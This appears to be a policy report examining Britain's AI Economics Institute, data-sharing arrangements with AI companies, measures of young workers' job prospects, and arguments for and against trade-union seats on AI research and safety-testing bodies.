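Bias does badly on all of these. Kyle pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects that tackle bias, and to his department's work on AI assurance, or ways to check that an AI system does what its supplier claims. The challenge opened in October 2023 with up to £400,000 in funding, compared with the £66 million a year that the institute advertises. It usefully pays people to develop solutions, but it doesn't examine each new frontier model. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up the department that had made the promise. The Equality and Human Rights Commission would be a natural body to take on this work, but it is short of money and has no arrangement for testing unreleased models.

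A stronger department is responsible for interference in elections. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, from July 2026, puts the risk on the government's public list of emergencies to prepare for. The institute moved into the Cabinet Office the same month, so the people who measure how well AI persuades voters now work in the department that plans for the consequences. The week before the listing, the government had announced measures that included tighter rules on political donations. But the register is a planning tool, and listing a risk doesn't commit anyone to finding out whether chatbots are changing votes.

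The institute still studies emotional reliance. If it stopped, a health department could pay for a similar trial using a public model, but it would find it harder to learn how millions of people use the leading chatbots, because only the developers have those records. The Microsoft agreement suggests that the institute can get companies to cooperate on such questions, and a department with no testing programme has less to offer them in return.

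The government could leave each topic with the body now responsible for it and have the institute provide technical help. The equality commission could ask the institute to run the test with 1,000 pairs of CVs on a model before release, then decide what the result means under discrimination law. This would respect Kyle's distinction, since the institute would take the measurements and leave the judgement to the commission. The developer would still have to agree, and it might be less willing to hand over a model if a regulator had written the test.

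## Who decides what is studied about jobs and growth

Britain has a separate research body for AI's effects on jobs, but not for bias or loneliness. The Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology jointly own the AI Economics Institute, which opened on June 8, 2026, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026). Its chair is Simon Johnson, an MIT professor and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics. The institute collects evidence on how AI affects productivity, employment and growth, and models what might happen next, but it doesn't set policy.

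### A small institute with a wide brief

The institute absorbed the AI and the Future of Work Unit, which ministers had set up to study the same subject across departments. In January the unit reviewed existing research in the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) and concluded that this research still left many of the most important policy questions unanswered. The unit published little else for months. In July the MP Justin Madders asked how many people worked there and when it would produce something, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Narayan replied that the unit had become the institute, which was still recruiting, and offered to send the headcount later.

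The institute did not yet have a director. An advert on Jobsgopublic, *Director, AI Economics Institute (AIEI)*, closed on August 3 and offered £105,000 to £162,500 a year for someone to work out the institute's structure, governance, pay and business case. By then the Prime Minister was breaking up the science department, one of the institute's two owners.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026) promises £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs and industry. It also lists an additional £23 million for the institute over three years, a little under £8 million a year, so the £10 million may include money the institute already had. The AI Security Institute advertises more than six times as much.

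The research questions are ambitious for that budget. According to the UK government's prospectus, *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), the institute will study which firms adopt AI and why, who benefits from higher productivity, and whether income is shifting from workers to the owners of capital. It will also study whether a few companies are capturing the profits and how far Britain depends on foreign computing power. The list does not include workplace surveillance or the pace of work, though the business department opened a separate consultation on workplace monitoring in July.

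### Who picks the questions and publishes the answers

Johnson, the director and a chief economist will shape the research agenda, but the government wants the questions to come from its own policy priorities. Officials are more likely to read research that helps them make a decision, but this approach risks leaving out questions that ministers would prefer to avoid.

The Treasury may be more interested in how to speed up AI adoption than in who loses from it, because it is counting on AI for growth. The government launched the institute at an AI Adoption Summit, and Narayan has since described the speed of adoption as the biggest influence on the health of the public finances, according to Head Topics' *UK AI Economics Institute Links Corporate Data with Tax Records*.

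The government also has a lot of control over what the public sees. The institute will publish "selected analysis" where this supports open debate. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), by contrast, announces its release dates in advance, so a minister can't quietly hold back a bad unemployment figure. PoliticsHome quotes a Whitehall source saying that the government had commissioned several pieces of research on AI and jobs, "none of it for external consumption".

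There is a good case for keeping some advice private. Officials should be able to work out what would happen if, say, a third of call-centre jobs disappeared in two years, without newspapers reporting the exercise as a forecast. If they had to publish everything, they might avoid studying the worst cases. The institute could still publish its regular data and methods on a fixed timetable.

Trade unions are not guaranteed a say in what the institute studies. Its advisory board will include people from "labour market institutions", which could mean unions, but the founding paper names no members. The institute will also continue the old unit's contacts with unions, with the stated aim of helping workers adapt and find new jobs. Unions have a stronger position in the Early Careers Jobs Alliance, which the government announced the same day to discuss entry-level work. Its co-chair is Mike Clancy,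 general secretary of the union Prospect, according to techUK, an association of technology companies.

### What the companies promised

The government signed a joint statement with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft when it launched the institute. The four companies promised to share "insights" about how people and businesses in Britain use AI, including by building on data and analysis they had already published. The government promised to set up a working group with them by the end of June. It also said it would use its own survey and administrative data for policy research, but didn't promise to share that data with the companies.

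The statement doesn't specify any dataset or delivery date. It also doesn't specify whether a company could block the institute from publishing findings based on that company's data, or whether other researchers could check those findings. In practice, each company decides what data to hand over, and the government decides what the institute publishes.

A separate agreement, the UK government's *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026), covers employers that use AI. Its 37 signatories include HSBC, BT, Rolls-Royce and several companies that sell AI tools, such as Microsoft and Salesforce. They share only aggregated and anonymised data, and they "remain in control of what they choose to provide". A bank that had halved its graduate intake could therefore describe its new training scheme and leave out the cut. The signatories are due to review progress in December.

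| Data | Who holds it | What the institute has been promised | Who controls release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft | Insights, building on published data | The companies decide what to share; the statement has no rules on publication |
| Employers' use of AI | 37 companies and other organisations | Aggregated data, examples and plans for staff | Each signatory decides what to share |
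| Hiring and skills | LinkedIn | The data partnership it had with the old unit | No stated rule; the first brief was a joint publication |
| Tax, business and survey records | The tax authority (HMRC) and the ONS | Talks about what they could make available | The government |

Head Topics reports that Johnson hopes to link data from companies and AI developers with tax records and HMRC's business register, so that the institute can see which jobs are disappearing and which are growing. He said in November that the AI companies had not refused any request for data. That is encouraging, but companies can easily agree to share figures they were already preparing to publish. The government had also received a similar promise in February 2025, when it agreed to work with Anthropic. That plan already included the company's Economic Index, which is based on anonymised conversations with its chatbot,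 according to Fortune (2025).

### The American arrangements

In the United States, the administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for the Labor Department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub with help from the government's statistical agencies. The hub would publish regular analyses and prepare for outcomes ranging from mild to severe. The plan gave it no budget or deadline. In June 2026, Rinehart (2026) was still recommending that Congress improve scenario planning and data on AI's economic effects, which suggests that the hub had not yet met this need.

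In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to tell the Labor Department how many people they had laid off because of AI. Unlike the British agreement, the bill would not let employers leave out embarrassing numbers. But employers would still have to decide whether AI caused a layoff, and they might blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or blame the economy for cuts that AI made possible.

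American statistical agencies have stronger publication rules than the British institute, but these rules don't protect the people who produce the figures. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after the bureau published weak employment numbers. The public still saw the numbers, but her successors may be more nervous about starting a new series on jobs lost to AI.

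### Three ways to measure young workers' prospects

Findings about AI's effect on young people depend heavily on what researchers choose to count. *Entry-level hiring in the UK*, the old AI & the Future of Work Unit's first work with LinkedIn, measured hiring. It was published on the day the institute opened and reported that hiring in Britain in April 2026 was 14% lower than a year before, and that entry-level hiring had fallen roughly in line with the rest of the market.

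A comparison of entry-level jobs with all jobs shows nothing unusual about the young, so the fall in hiring looks like the result of a weak economy. The same data show hiring down 29% for accountants, 28% for graphic designers and 27% for software engineers, while hiring for sales and customer-facing jobs grew. A researcher who compares entry-level accountants with entry-level salespeople will therefore find a pattern that AI could explain, though a slump in the industries that employ accountants and engineers could also explain it.

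Blake Lawit, LinkedIn's chief legal officer, said the rise in interest rates since 2022 was the likely cause of slow hiring, The National (2026) reports. He may well be right, but LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft, which sells AI to employers, and outsiders can't properly test his explanation without the underlying records.

Narayan went further in July when he told MPs, citing the June publication, that British data showed no net job loss and no systematic pattern by age, sex or region. Hiring figures alone can't support that claim, because they don't show how many people left their jobs. Johnson sounded more worried about the future. In an interview with Wong (2026), *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China’s ‘over-automation’ problem*, he said AI was likely to replace many people who do routine tasks, including white-collar workers early in their careers.

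The best-known American research measures employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, economists at Stanford, reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A job is exposed if AI could do many of its tasks. Their earlier paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, which show how many people each employer has on its payroll.

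A 19% gap compares employment in two groups, so it doesn't mean that 19% of the jobs disappeared. Suppose each group had 100 young workers before chatbots arrived. If the group in exposed jobs shrank to 89 and the comparison group grew to 110, the gap would be 19%, but only 11 jobs would have gone. If the exposed group stayed at 100 and the comparison group grew to about 123, the gap would be the same with no jobs lost. The August paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

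The Banque de France, the French central bank, found in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in total headcount.

This can be consistent with the American result. A firm with 100 permanent staff might normally lose ten people a year and hire ten. If it hires only six, and only six leave because jobs elsewhere are scarce, it still has 100 staff. But the number aged 22 to 25 will soon fall, because people keep turning 26 and fewer new ones arrive. An American researcher counting young employees would notice the change well before anyone counting the whole workforce. Dismissing permanent staff is also expensive in France, so employers who want fewer people have a particular reason to cut recruitment first.

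The choice of measure affects what a government does. A minister who sees only total headcount might conclude that AI has done little harm so far. With figures on permanent hiring by age, the same minister might pay for apprenticeships now, before a whole group of graduates misses its first few years of experience.

Britain's public statistics on AI and jobs have gaps. The ONS asks businesses how AI has affected their headcount, but leaves analysis of graduate employment to the Department for Education, whose figures cover only England. The institute could also learn from other countries. In August the Chancellor, John Healey, announced plans to share evidence with the other G7 governments where this was in Britain's interest, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*.

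### What usage data would add

Exposure is only an estimate of what AI could do. Two accounting firms have the same exposure even if one has given every trainee's work to an AI agent and the other has banned chatbots. AI companies can see the difference, because they know which tasks customers hand over and how often.

In their 2025 paper, the Stanford economists used Anthropic's data to separate occupations where people mostly got AI to do a task for them from those where they mostly used it to learn or to improve their own work. The fall in young people's employment was concentrated in the first group. Data like this is useful because a measure of exposure alone would have mixed the two groups together.

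But the published figures leave out much of what employers do because they generally exclude business accounts, Head Topics reports. That is a serious omission if businesses use AI differently from individuals, as they seem to. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* describes an OpenAI analysis in which the heaviest users mostly worked through its coding agent, while individual users mostly didn't. Studying only personal accounts would probably underestimate how much work companies were delegating.

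The institute could run a much better test with business accounts and tax records. An AI company would supply the month when each business customer began using an agent heavily, and HMRC would supply the number and ages of that customer's employees. Researchers could then compare hiring before and after that month with hiring at similar firms that had not adopted the agent. They would need to be careful, because financial trouble might lead a firm both to adopt AI and to stop hiring.

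The AI companies' business customers might object, since they would reveal a good deal about their plans to the tax authority. The institute could let researchers use the linked records in a secure setting and publish only results for large groups of firms. It would still need data from several AI companies, because a customer that stopped using one company's agent might have switched to another's.

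### A separate institute or a joint one

In February 2026 Lord Clement-Jones asked in the House of Lords whether the AI Security Institute had the expertise to assess risks to the labour market. The minister, Lord Leong, pointed to the Future of Work Unit instead, as Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2026) records. The government has since strengthened this separation of responsibilities by creating a second institute, modelled on the AI Security Institute but with different owners and a different subject.

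The division makes sense if AI's economic effects depend mainly on what employers do. A test can show that a model prepares accounts accurately, but not whether firms will trust it, whether their customers will accept it, or whether cheaper accounts will increase demand for accountants. Those are questions for economists with access to payroll records. The AI Security Institute's staff mostly have other strengths, and its urgent security work has already tended to crowd out research on society.

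Separation may also make it easier to publish economic research. Much of what the testers learn is secret for good reasons, and economists in the same organisation might have their results treated with the same caution. Separation also makes it less likely that a company annoyed by a report on job losses will delay sending the testers its next model, although a determined company could still retaliate, since both institutes deal with several of the same companies.

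The argument for a joint institute is mainly about speed. Payroll data can only show a change after it has happened, whereas the AI Security Institute sometimes sees models before their release. If its staff found that an unreleased model could do a month of routine bookkeeping without help, when the previous one had needed constant correction, economists who knew this could warn the Treasury before employers had tried the model. The prospectus recognises the value of such knowledge by listing the AI Security Institute among the bodies that will help with scenarios.

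However, the present tests would often be unsuitable for this purpose. A model's ability to break into a simulated network reveals little about whether it can do bookkeeping, so the testers would have to add exercises based on ordinary jobs, and economists would have to help choose them. This would take the testers extra time with each new model. The extra work would be worthwhile if a sudden improvement in AI could change employers' behaviour within months, but much less so if firms usually took years to reorganise.

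The two institutes could do this work together without merging. They would first need the developers' permission, because a company that lends the government an unreleased model for security testing may not want the Treasury to know which jobs the model can do.

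## Arguments for and against seats for workers' representatives

When the AI Economics Institute opened, the UK government promised four AI companies a working group and promised to keep in touch with trade unions. Companies in a working group can press for a particular study, while the unions may hear of it only afterwards. People call both arrangements "having a say", so those arguing about workers' representatives can easily misunderstand each other, with one side defending consultation while the other objects to a veto.

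### Six forms of involvement

Suppose the institute wants to study what AI agents are doing to trainee accountants. It could involve a union in six ways, roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. Informing: the institute sends the union its findings.
2. Consulting: it asks for comments on the plan, then decides for itself.
3. An advisory seat: someone from the union attends the meetings where the institute discusses its plans, and can object but can't vote.
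4. Joint research: the union helps design the study and finds trainees to take part.
5. A governing seat: the union's nominee votes on which studies to fund.
6. A veto: the union can stop the study or block its publication.

Joint research fits this scale least well, because a union can shape one study in detail but have no influence over the rest of the budget. The table places five existing or planned arrangements on the scale, none of which includes a veto.

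| Body | Form | Labour's share | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK panel on government use of AI | Advisory seat | One of 14 external members | Ministers can ignore the advice |
| UK Future of Work Unit's expert panel | Advisory seat | One of five members named in January 2026 | The unit no longer exists separately |
| US National Science Foundation's technology directorate | Advisory seats and joint research | Required by law, with no number given | Depends on an unsympathetic administration |
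| US center's research consortium | Joint research | One union body in 2024, none in October 2026 | NIST restricts what members say about it |
| California's CalCompute consortium | Closest to a governing seat | Three of 14 members | It only drafts a plan, and needs funding first |

The first of these seats belongs to Adam Cantwell-Corn, who leads on AI policy at the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 47 British unions with 5.3 million members. The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* lists his fellow members, who include a bank's head of responsible AI, two professors, and the founder of the parenting website Mumsnet. The panel advises ministers on AI in public services and has no role in testing frontier models.

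Members of the Government Digital Service's Responsible AI Advisory Panel are unpaid and give one or two hours a month, according to its terms of reference, *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2025). The panel's chair, Tennison, writes in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026) that the panel is "not a governance body" and can't vouch for how responsibly public bodies use AI.

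Cantwell-Corn isn't strictly a delegate either. The Government Digital Service's *Role specification for external panel members* invited individuals to apply and asked for expertise, not a group's backing. The TUC still treats the seat as its own. In its newsletter, carried in WiredGov's *Workers and Machines #2*, it promised that he would work closely with unions to make sure the panel heard their views.

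Mike Clancy of the union Prospect joined the Future of Work Unit's panel in January 2026. Bectu's *Government appoints Mike Clancy to new AI and future of work panel* (2026) names four other members: two economists, a researcher from the Institute for the Future of Work and someone from the employers' group CBI. Five months later the unit became part of the AI Economics Institute. The institute's founding paper describes a new advisory board but doesn't mention the old panel, so it is unclear whether Clancy kept his place.

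Advisory seats for unions are common in British economic policy. The Industrial Strategy Advisory Council's *Membership* lists trade unionists alongside business leaders and academics, with a Microsoft executive as chair. Mike Clancy of the union Prospect also advises the new agency that enforces employment law, according to Bectu's *Prospect’s Mike Clancy appointed to Fair Work Agency Advisory Board* (2026). An AI Economics Institute with no union member on its board would therefore be slightly unusual. But Clancy's several appointments suggest that unions have few people to fill such seats.

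In the United States, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 requires the National Science Foundation's technology directorate to involve labour organisations and to include them on its advisory committee. In 2024 the foundation agreed a five-year research partnership with the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. In *Building a pro-worker AI innovation strategy*, Cantwell-Corn presents this as a model for Britain but adds that the second Trump administration has put the programmes under threat.

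The US center's consortium brought outside organisations into its research, and NIST's founding list (2024) included the AFL-CIO Technology Institute as a provisional member. NIST has since renamed the consortium and widened its purpose. NIST's October 2026 list includes the National Retail Federation and several technology trade associations, but no union.

NIST does not say why the AFL-CIO is no longer on the consortium's member list, and its absence does not show that it was expelled. Hugging Face and the Electronic Privacy Information Center have also gone from the list, and NIST had sent existing members new agreements to sign. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, these agreements allow members to describe their participation only in wording that NIST supplies, and require them to send NIST the draft of any opinion article for clearance. A union that expects to criticise the government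 in public might well refuse to sign. Unions can still apply to join, since membership is open to any organisation that has relevant expertise and passes NIST's checks.

California's planned seats come closest to giving labour a formal share in AI safety work. The California State Assembly says CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, is intended to support AI research and safety testing. An early version of the bill, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), listed labour organisations as one source of members but reserved no places for them. The final text, published by Counsel Stack, gives them three places, the same number as ethicists and consumer advocates.

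However, the Speaker of the Assembly, not the unions, picks the three people. The consortium would recommend how to run CalCompute and who should use it, then dissolve after reporting. Its report is due by January 1, 2027, but it can't start work until the legislature provides money, which appears not to have happened.

### What unions have asked for

Unions have complained about being excluded from AI safety since the Bletchley summit in November 2023, when the TUC and two digital-rights groups organised an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. It had more than 100 signatories, including the AFL-CIO and Amnesty International. The signatories wrote that the summit had "marginalised" the workers and communities most affected by AI, according to the British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI*. They were objecting to who had been at the summit, and the UK institute was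 only being launched that week.

The TUC's later requests, made in August 2025, were about research funding. It wanted the government to require public research bodies to "actively engage" with workers and unions over their plans, funding and evaluation whenever a technology would directly affect workers. It named UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes most public research money, along with Innovate UK and the Catapult Network, which help businesses develop new technology. It also wanted public money for joint research by unions, universities and companies.

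In its 2026 evidence to the Business and Trade Committee, the TUC asked the science department to "mandate worker engagement in the governance" of the same three bodies. That sounds closer to asking for a seat, but the TUC did not specify a number of seats or a right to vote, and a yearly meeting with the board might satisfy the request. The TUC is far more specific about companies. It wants employees to elect a third of the directors in firms with more than 250 staff.

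Neither set of recommendations on research governance names the AI Security Institute. Both list the funders only as examples, so the TUC could add the institute without changing its principle. However, a union seat on a body that tests frontier models would extend what the TUC has proposed.

American unions have concentrated on employers and the law. In spring 2026, 40 organisations led by the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups wrote to Congress about AI legislation. They asked for national protections for workers that states could strengthen, and urged a new commission of House Democrats to listen to members who understood labour issues. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) contains no request for seats on any safety body. The signatories included two groups best known for their work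 on AI safety, Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute, so the labour and AI safety movements can work together.

The same four organisations have since published policy briefs on unemployment insurance and collective bargaining. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, they argue that workers need "countervailing power" when employers introduce AI. Unions understandably put bargaining first, because a collective agreement can bind an employer, while a seat on a research panel gives a union one voice in a discussion that ministers may ignore.

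### Knowing how systems fail in use

Unions most often argue that people who do a job know things about it that researchers don't. Mary Towers, who led the TUC's work on AI at the time of the Bletchley summit, called workers "the true experts on their roles" in an interview with the Royal Academy of Engineering.

Cantwell-Corn's main example is the Legal Aid Agency, which pays for lawyers for people who can't afford them. In 2016 it began using an automated system to assess barristers' claims for payment. Nobody had consulted the case workers who did this by hand. The system got 19% of claims wrong, compared with 3% for the case workers. A representative of the civil service union PCS was central to finding the fault and getting it fixed.

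This is one case, chosen by an advocate, and the software was much simpler than a frontier model. The case is good evidence that the agency should have asked its staff, but the agency could have done that by letting ten case workers try the system for a fortnight. The union representative also found the problem without having a seat on any national body.

The panel that Cantwell-Corn sits on has met a similar problem. Tennison reports that public bodies find it hard to test chatbots, partly because they have no collections of real queries with good and bad answers. Benefits advisers could put together such a collection better than almost anyone, though they could do it as part of their job.

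Unions can reply that researchers only ask about problems they already suspect. At the water company described earlier, engineers forgot how to run the pumps by hand after AI took over the scheduling. A questionnaire about the software's reliability would have shown excellent results every year. An engineer with regular access to the researchers might have told them that nobody had practised manual control since the spring. This argument justifies frequent contact with people who use the technology, and it supports an advisory seat better than a single consultation, but it doesn't establish that the person has to come from a union.

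### Choosing the questions

A second argument, based more on fairness than on knowledge, is that people who bear the effects of a technology should help decide what the government finds out about it. If AI agents replace trainee accountants, for example, the trainees lose their start in the profession, while the economists studying them lose nothing.

The AI Economics Institute's research questions leave out surveillance and the pace of work, both of which the TUC put near the centre of its evidence to MPs. The TUC cited an Oxford study of Uber which found that drivers' hourly earnings before costs fell from over £22 to just over £19 after the company introduced algorithmic pay in 2023. It also cited research at an American technology firm whose employees took up AI to save time and ended up working faster, on more tasks, for more of the day. A union member on the institute's board would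 very probably have asked why these subjects were missing.

Critics can answer that ministers already represent the people affected, and more of them than unions do. A small shopkeeper, for example, gains if AI makes bookkeeping cheaper, but has no union. If everyone whom AI affects deserves a seat, the board would need to be as large as Parliament, which already represents them.

But ministers have given some outside interests more access than others. The four AI companies got their working group, and more than 30 organisations have agreed to share data on their use of AI. The list in the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* contains employers, technology suppliers and business associations but, despite the title, no union. The release promises workers a say in how their own employers introduce AI, but not in what the government studies.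 The case for a union seat therefore rests mainly on balance, and would be weaker if the institute gave the companies as little access as it gives unions.

Polling partly supports the TUC. A survey of 2,605 adults in July 2025 found that over half of voters wanted workers, unions and the public to have a democratic role in shaping innovation. Because the finding combines the three groups, it doesn't show whether those voters would prefer a union official or a panel of ordinary citizens.

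### Steering towards aid or replacement

Some economists and most unions think research can influence whether technology helps people do their jobs or does the jobs for them. A hospital could use the same language model to write up a nurse's notes or to manage with fewer nurses. The TUC therefore wants conditions on public research funding, so that the money goes to technology that helps workers and doesn't deskill or replace them.

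Joint research gives some idea of how this might work. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have worked with hotel and catering staff to develop tools for allocating their work, and with transport workers on policy for automated buses and trains. Shipton's *Employees must have a say before AI is introduced to workplaces* describes a workshop in Wales where 20 union representatives discussed rota software that would let staff choose the tasks that suited them and then share out whatever nobody had picked. The representatives hoped the time saved could lead to a shorter working week. An engineer asked to cut a care home's costs would probably have designed different software.

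The economist Carl-Benedikt Frey told MPs, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that technology can help an occupation and still hurt the people in it. He said digital systems turned some bank staff into relationship managers, but that this may have done nothing for the tellers who previously had those jobs. A union that steered research towards "helping workers" would still have to choose which workers to help, and its present members would have the most influence over that choice.

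A representative could at least make that choice visible by insisting that a study follow the tellers as well as the relationship managers. The larger problem is that the argument applies to bodies that fund technology, while safety bodies mostly measure technology that companies have already built. The TUC was sensible to start with UKRI, which received £25 billion over three years, or about £8.3 billion a year, more than 100 times the annual funding the AI Security Institute advertises.

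The AI Economics Institute falls somewhere in between. It won't build anything, but the UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI) prospectus* includes a question about the conditions for "pro-worker AI", and the answer could influence grants and taxes. Its chair, Simon Johnson, also helps run an MIT research centre on inequality and the future of work. An expert-led institute can evidently take up the subject without a union telling it to, at least while its chair has those interests.

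### Hearing about problems early

Unions also hear from many workplaces, so they can spot problems that look like isolated cases to each employer. If nurses at six hospitals each report that a triage tool underrates the same symptom, their union can connect the six cases. Its officials can raise the matter without risking their jobs, because the hospitals don't employ them.

One argument against seats is that safety bodies have, or could have, other ways to learn of problems. The EU's AI Office has an anonymous inbox for whistleblowers, and British MPs want compulsory incident reports. But whistleblowers usually wait until they are sure that something is badly wrong, and companies report what the rules define as an incident. The nurses' complaint might not meet either standard.

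A bigger gap is that most workplaces don't have a union channel. In a survey by IPPR (2026), a centre-left think tank, half of workers said they had no say in decisions about AI at work. A union might also keep a complaint for its next negotiation with the hospital, or give it to a newspaper first. A safety body could get much of the benefit without giving the union a seat, by promising to log every union report and answer it within a month. But a union official who attended the body's meetings would find out sooner if the reports were piling up unread.

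### Secrets a delegate can't pass on

The most serious objection to a union seat on a testing body is secrecy. The government carries out only its most basic vetting on members of the panel that Cantwell-Corn sits on, and the panel can't review projects classified above "official-sensitive", which is within the lowest of Britain's three classification levels. Tests of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent involve much more dangerous knowledge.

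A union official could apply for a higher clearance, as many union members in the civil service and defence already have. But the official still couldn't discuss a test with anybody outside the room, and a delegate is useful to members because he or she can ask what they think and tell them what happened. A delegate who can't do that is in effect an extra expert adviser, and the government might as well choose that person for expertise.

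Outsiders can take part in less secret work on chemical and biological security. NIST's consortium, for example, is restarting a group on the subject in which members share ideas about how to measure the risks. A union could join a discussion like that without seeing the results for any particular model, but the restrictions on what members can say would still make it hard for the union to report back.

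### Technical competence

Towers told the Royal Academy of Engineering that the TUC saw defining frontier AI as "quite a distant and technical question". The TUC preferred to concentrate on what AI was already doing to workers. That was a reasonable priority for a union in 2023, but someone with that view would contribute little to discussing how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities.

Her solution for committees inside companies was to make employers pay for an expert to assist the workers' side. A safety body could do the same, perhaps with money from IPPR's proposed levy on employers, part of which would pay for worker representation. The objection also applies more to running tests than to choosing what to study. A bus driver doesn't need to understand neural networks to ask what happens to the timetable when the scheduling system fails. California's law sensibly addresses the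 objection by putting four AI experts on the same body as the three labour representatives.

### Whom unions represent

The TUC's 5.3 million members make up fewer than one in six people in work in Britain. Even counting unions outside the TUC, fewer than a quarter of employees belong to a union, and in the United States about a tenth do. Membership is much higher in the public sector than in private companies, and higher among older workers than younger ones.

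This matters for research on AI because the clearest signs of trouble so far concern people in their early twenties applying for private-sector office jobs. A graduate who can't get a first job in accountancy or software usually has no union. Freelance illustrators, whom the TUC describes as badly affected, often have nobody to bargain with.

Unions argue that no other organisation represents working people better, and that their leaders at least have to win elections. That is true when they are compared with the other organisations available. Nobody elected the bank's AI specialist to speak for customers on the government's panel, or the head of a charity to speak for volunteers. But if a union claims a seat on this basis, its representative should have to show where a view came from. A board could ask for a short survey of non-members in the industry before it treated a union's position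 as the workers' position.

### Bargaining interests and delay

A union official on a research board would still have to negotiate with employers, which could bias the official's decisions about research. The official might press for a study of job losses at a bank just before pay talks there, or try to hold back a finding that a hospital works better with fewer clerks. In *The Licence to Obstruct*, the political commentator Towler interprets IPPR's call for more worker control in roughly this way, although he accepts that the harms workers report are real.

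How serious this risk is depends on the representative's role. Someone with a veto could bury the finding about clerks, while someone with an advisory seat could only argue against it, in front of colleagues who knew whom they represented. Companies have interests at least as strong, and Microsoft's subsidiary LinkedIn has already co-written a government publication on hiring. The usual remedies, which work about as well for unions as for companies, are to make everyone declare their interests and to settle the method and publication date before anyone has seen the results.

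The same distinction applies to delay. When a developer hands over a model ten days before launch, testers can't wait for a board to approve each experiment, and unions don't need a vote on those decisions. A board that meets four times a year to discuss the coming year's subjects would hardly slow the work. The government's panel on public-sector AI meets about that often, so its members are more likely to be too late to change a project than to delay one.

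### The claims of other groups

Patients, parents, disabled people and small businesses can reasonably ask for a seat if unions get one. Tennison admits that even with 14 members from very different backgrounds, her panel can't represent every community affected by AI in public services. A board that tried to represent them all would be too large to make decisions, and each member would speak for a narrower group.

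Supporters of a union seat have a decent argument when the subject is work, since employees have the most at stake. The argument weakens as the subject moves further from the workplace. For a study of lonely teenagers and chatbots, a parents' group or a youth charity would have a better claim than the TUC.

### The case for leaving it to experts

Supporters of expert-led research argue that AI findings are more likely to persuade both employers and unions if they come from economists who have no stake in the outcome and use data that others can check. Both sides can quote the official unemployment rate in pay talks because neither had a hand in producing it. If the institute's board had bargained over which jobs to study, a company or union that disliked the result could blame the other side.

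Experts can also study people whom no organisation represents. The Stanford economists used payroll records that include young workers whether or not they belong to a union, and they found the gap in employment without anyone lobbying for the study. The weakness of relying on experts is that they have employers. The AI Economics Institute's economists may be independent in their methods but much less so in what they study and publish. Ministers who want expert-led research to be trusted could start by letting the experts publish their findings.

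There are also ways to hear from workers without giving anyone a seat:

- **Surveys** reach people whom unions don't. Towler quotes a result from the IPPR research that is easy to miss: 21% of workers said AI had made their working life worse, and 20% said it had improved it. IPPR's press release gave the first figure but not the second. An official who mostly hears complaints would have a similar blind spot, whereas anyone can check a published survey.
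- **Commissioned studies** let an institute pay a university to work with a union on one subject, with the university responsible for the method. The union gets to influence the questions, and the institute can choose a different partner for the next study. The AI Economics Institute already plans to commission outside research.
- **Citizens' panels** bring together people chosen by lottery to resemble the population. They hear from experts on several sides, discuss the subject over a few weekends and make recommendations.

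Citizens' panels answer more of the objections to union seats than any other option does. Their members include the unemployed, the self-employed and the retired. The panels don't negotiate pay and have no institution to protect. In 2020 six House of Commons committees used one to discuss how Britain should reduce its carbon emissions, and its 108 members met over six weekends. A similar panel could consider whether the AI Security Institute should spend more on research into emotional reliance or into the loss of skills. Specialists have no special authority over that question because it is about what people value.

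But a citizens' panel disbands once it has made its recommendations. Its organisers choose the question and the speakers, and when ministers ignore the recommendations a year later, there may be nobody left to complain. A union will still be there, with members who noticed and the staff and press office to object. The two could be used together. A citizens' panel could set broad priorities every few years, and an advisory board that includes a union member could check what the institute did about them.

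### Studies of jobs and tests for weapons

Most of the arguments for a seat are strong for economic research. People disagree about which questions to study, workers know things that payroll records leave out, and a study usually takes months. Very little of the planning is secret. Unions negotiate with some firms, so they should not see individual firms' tax records, but a board can decide to study trainee accountants without looking at any company's file. An advisory seat would cause the institute little difficulty here, and a workers' representative might have got surveillance added to the list.

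Almost none of the arguments for workers' seats work for tests of whether a model can help someone make biological or chemical weapons. An engineered pandemic would harm everybody, so workers have no greater claim to choose the tests than anyone else. A union has no special knowledge of what to ask the model. It also couldn't share the answers with its members, and it shouldn't want to.

The case for workers' seats is less clear-cut for cyber tests. The AI Security Institute's simulated networhad nobody defending them. People who work in real control rooms could tell the testers how staff respond at night, which alarms operators ignore and how long it takes to reach an engineer. AI companies' engineers are workers too, and they are likely to know about a badly isolated test environment before any government does. In both cases, the testers need to hear from these workers directly, under suitable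 clearance or whistleblower protection, more than they need a representative at board level.

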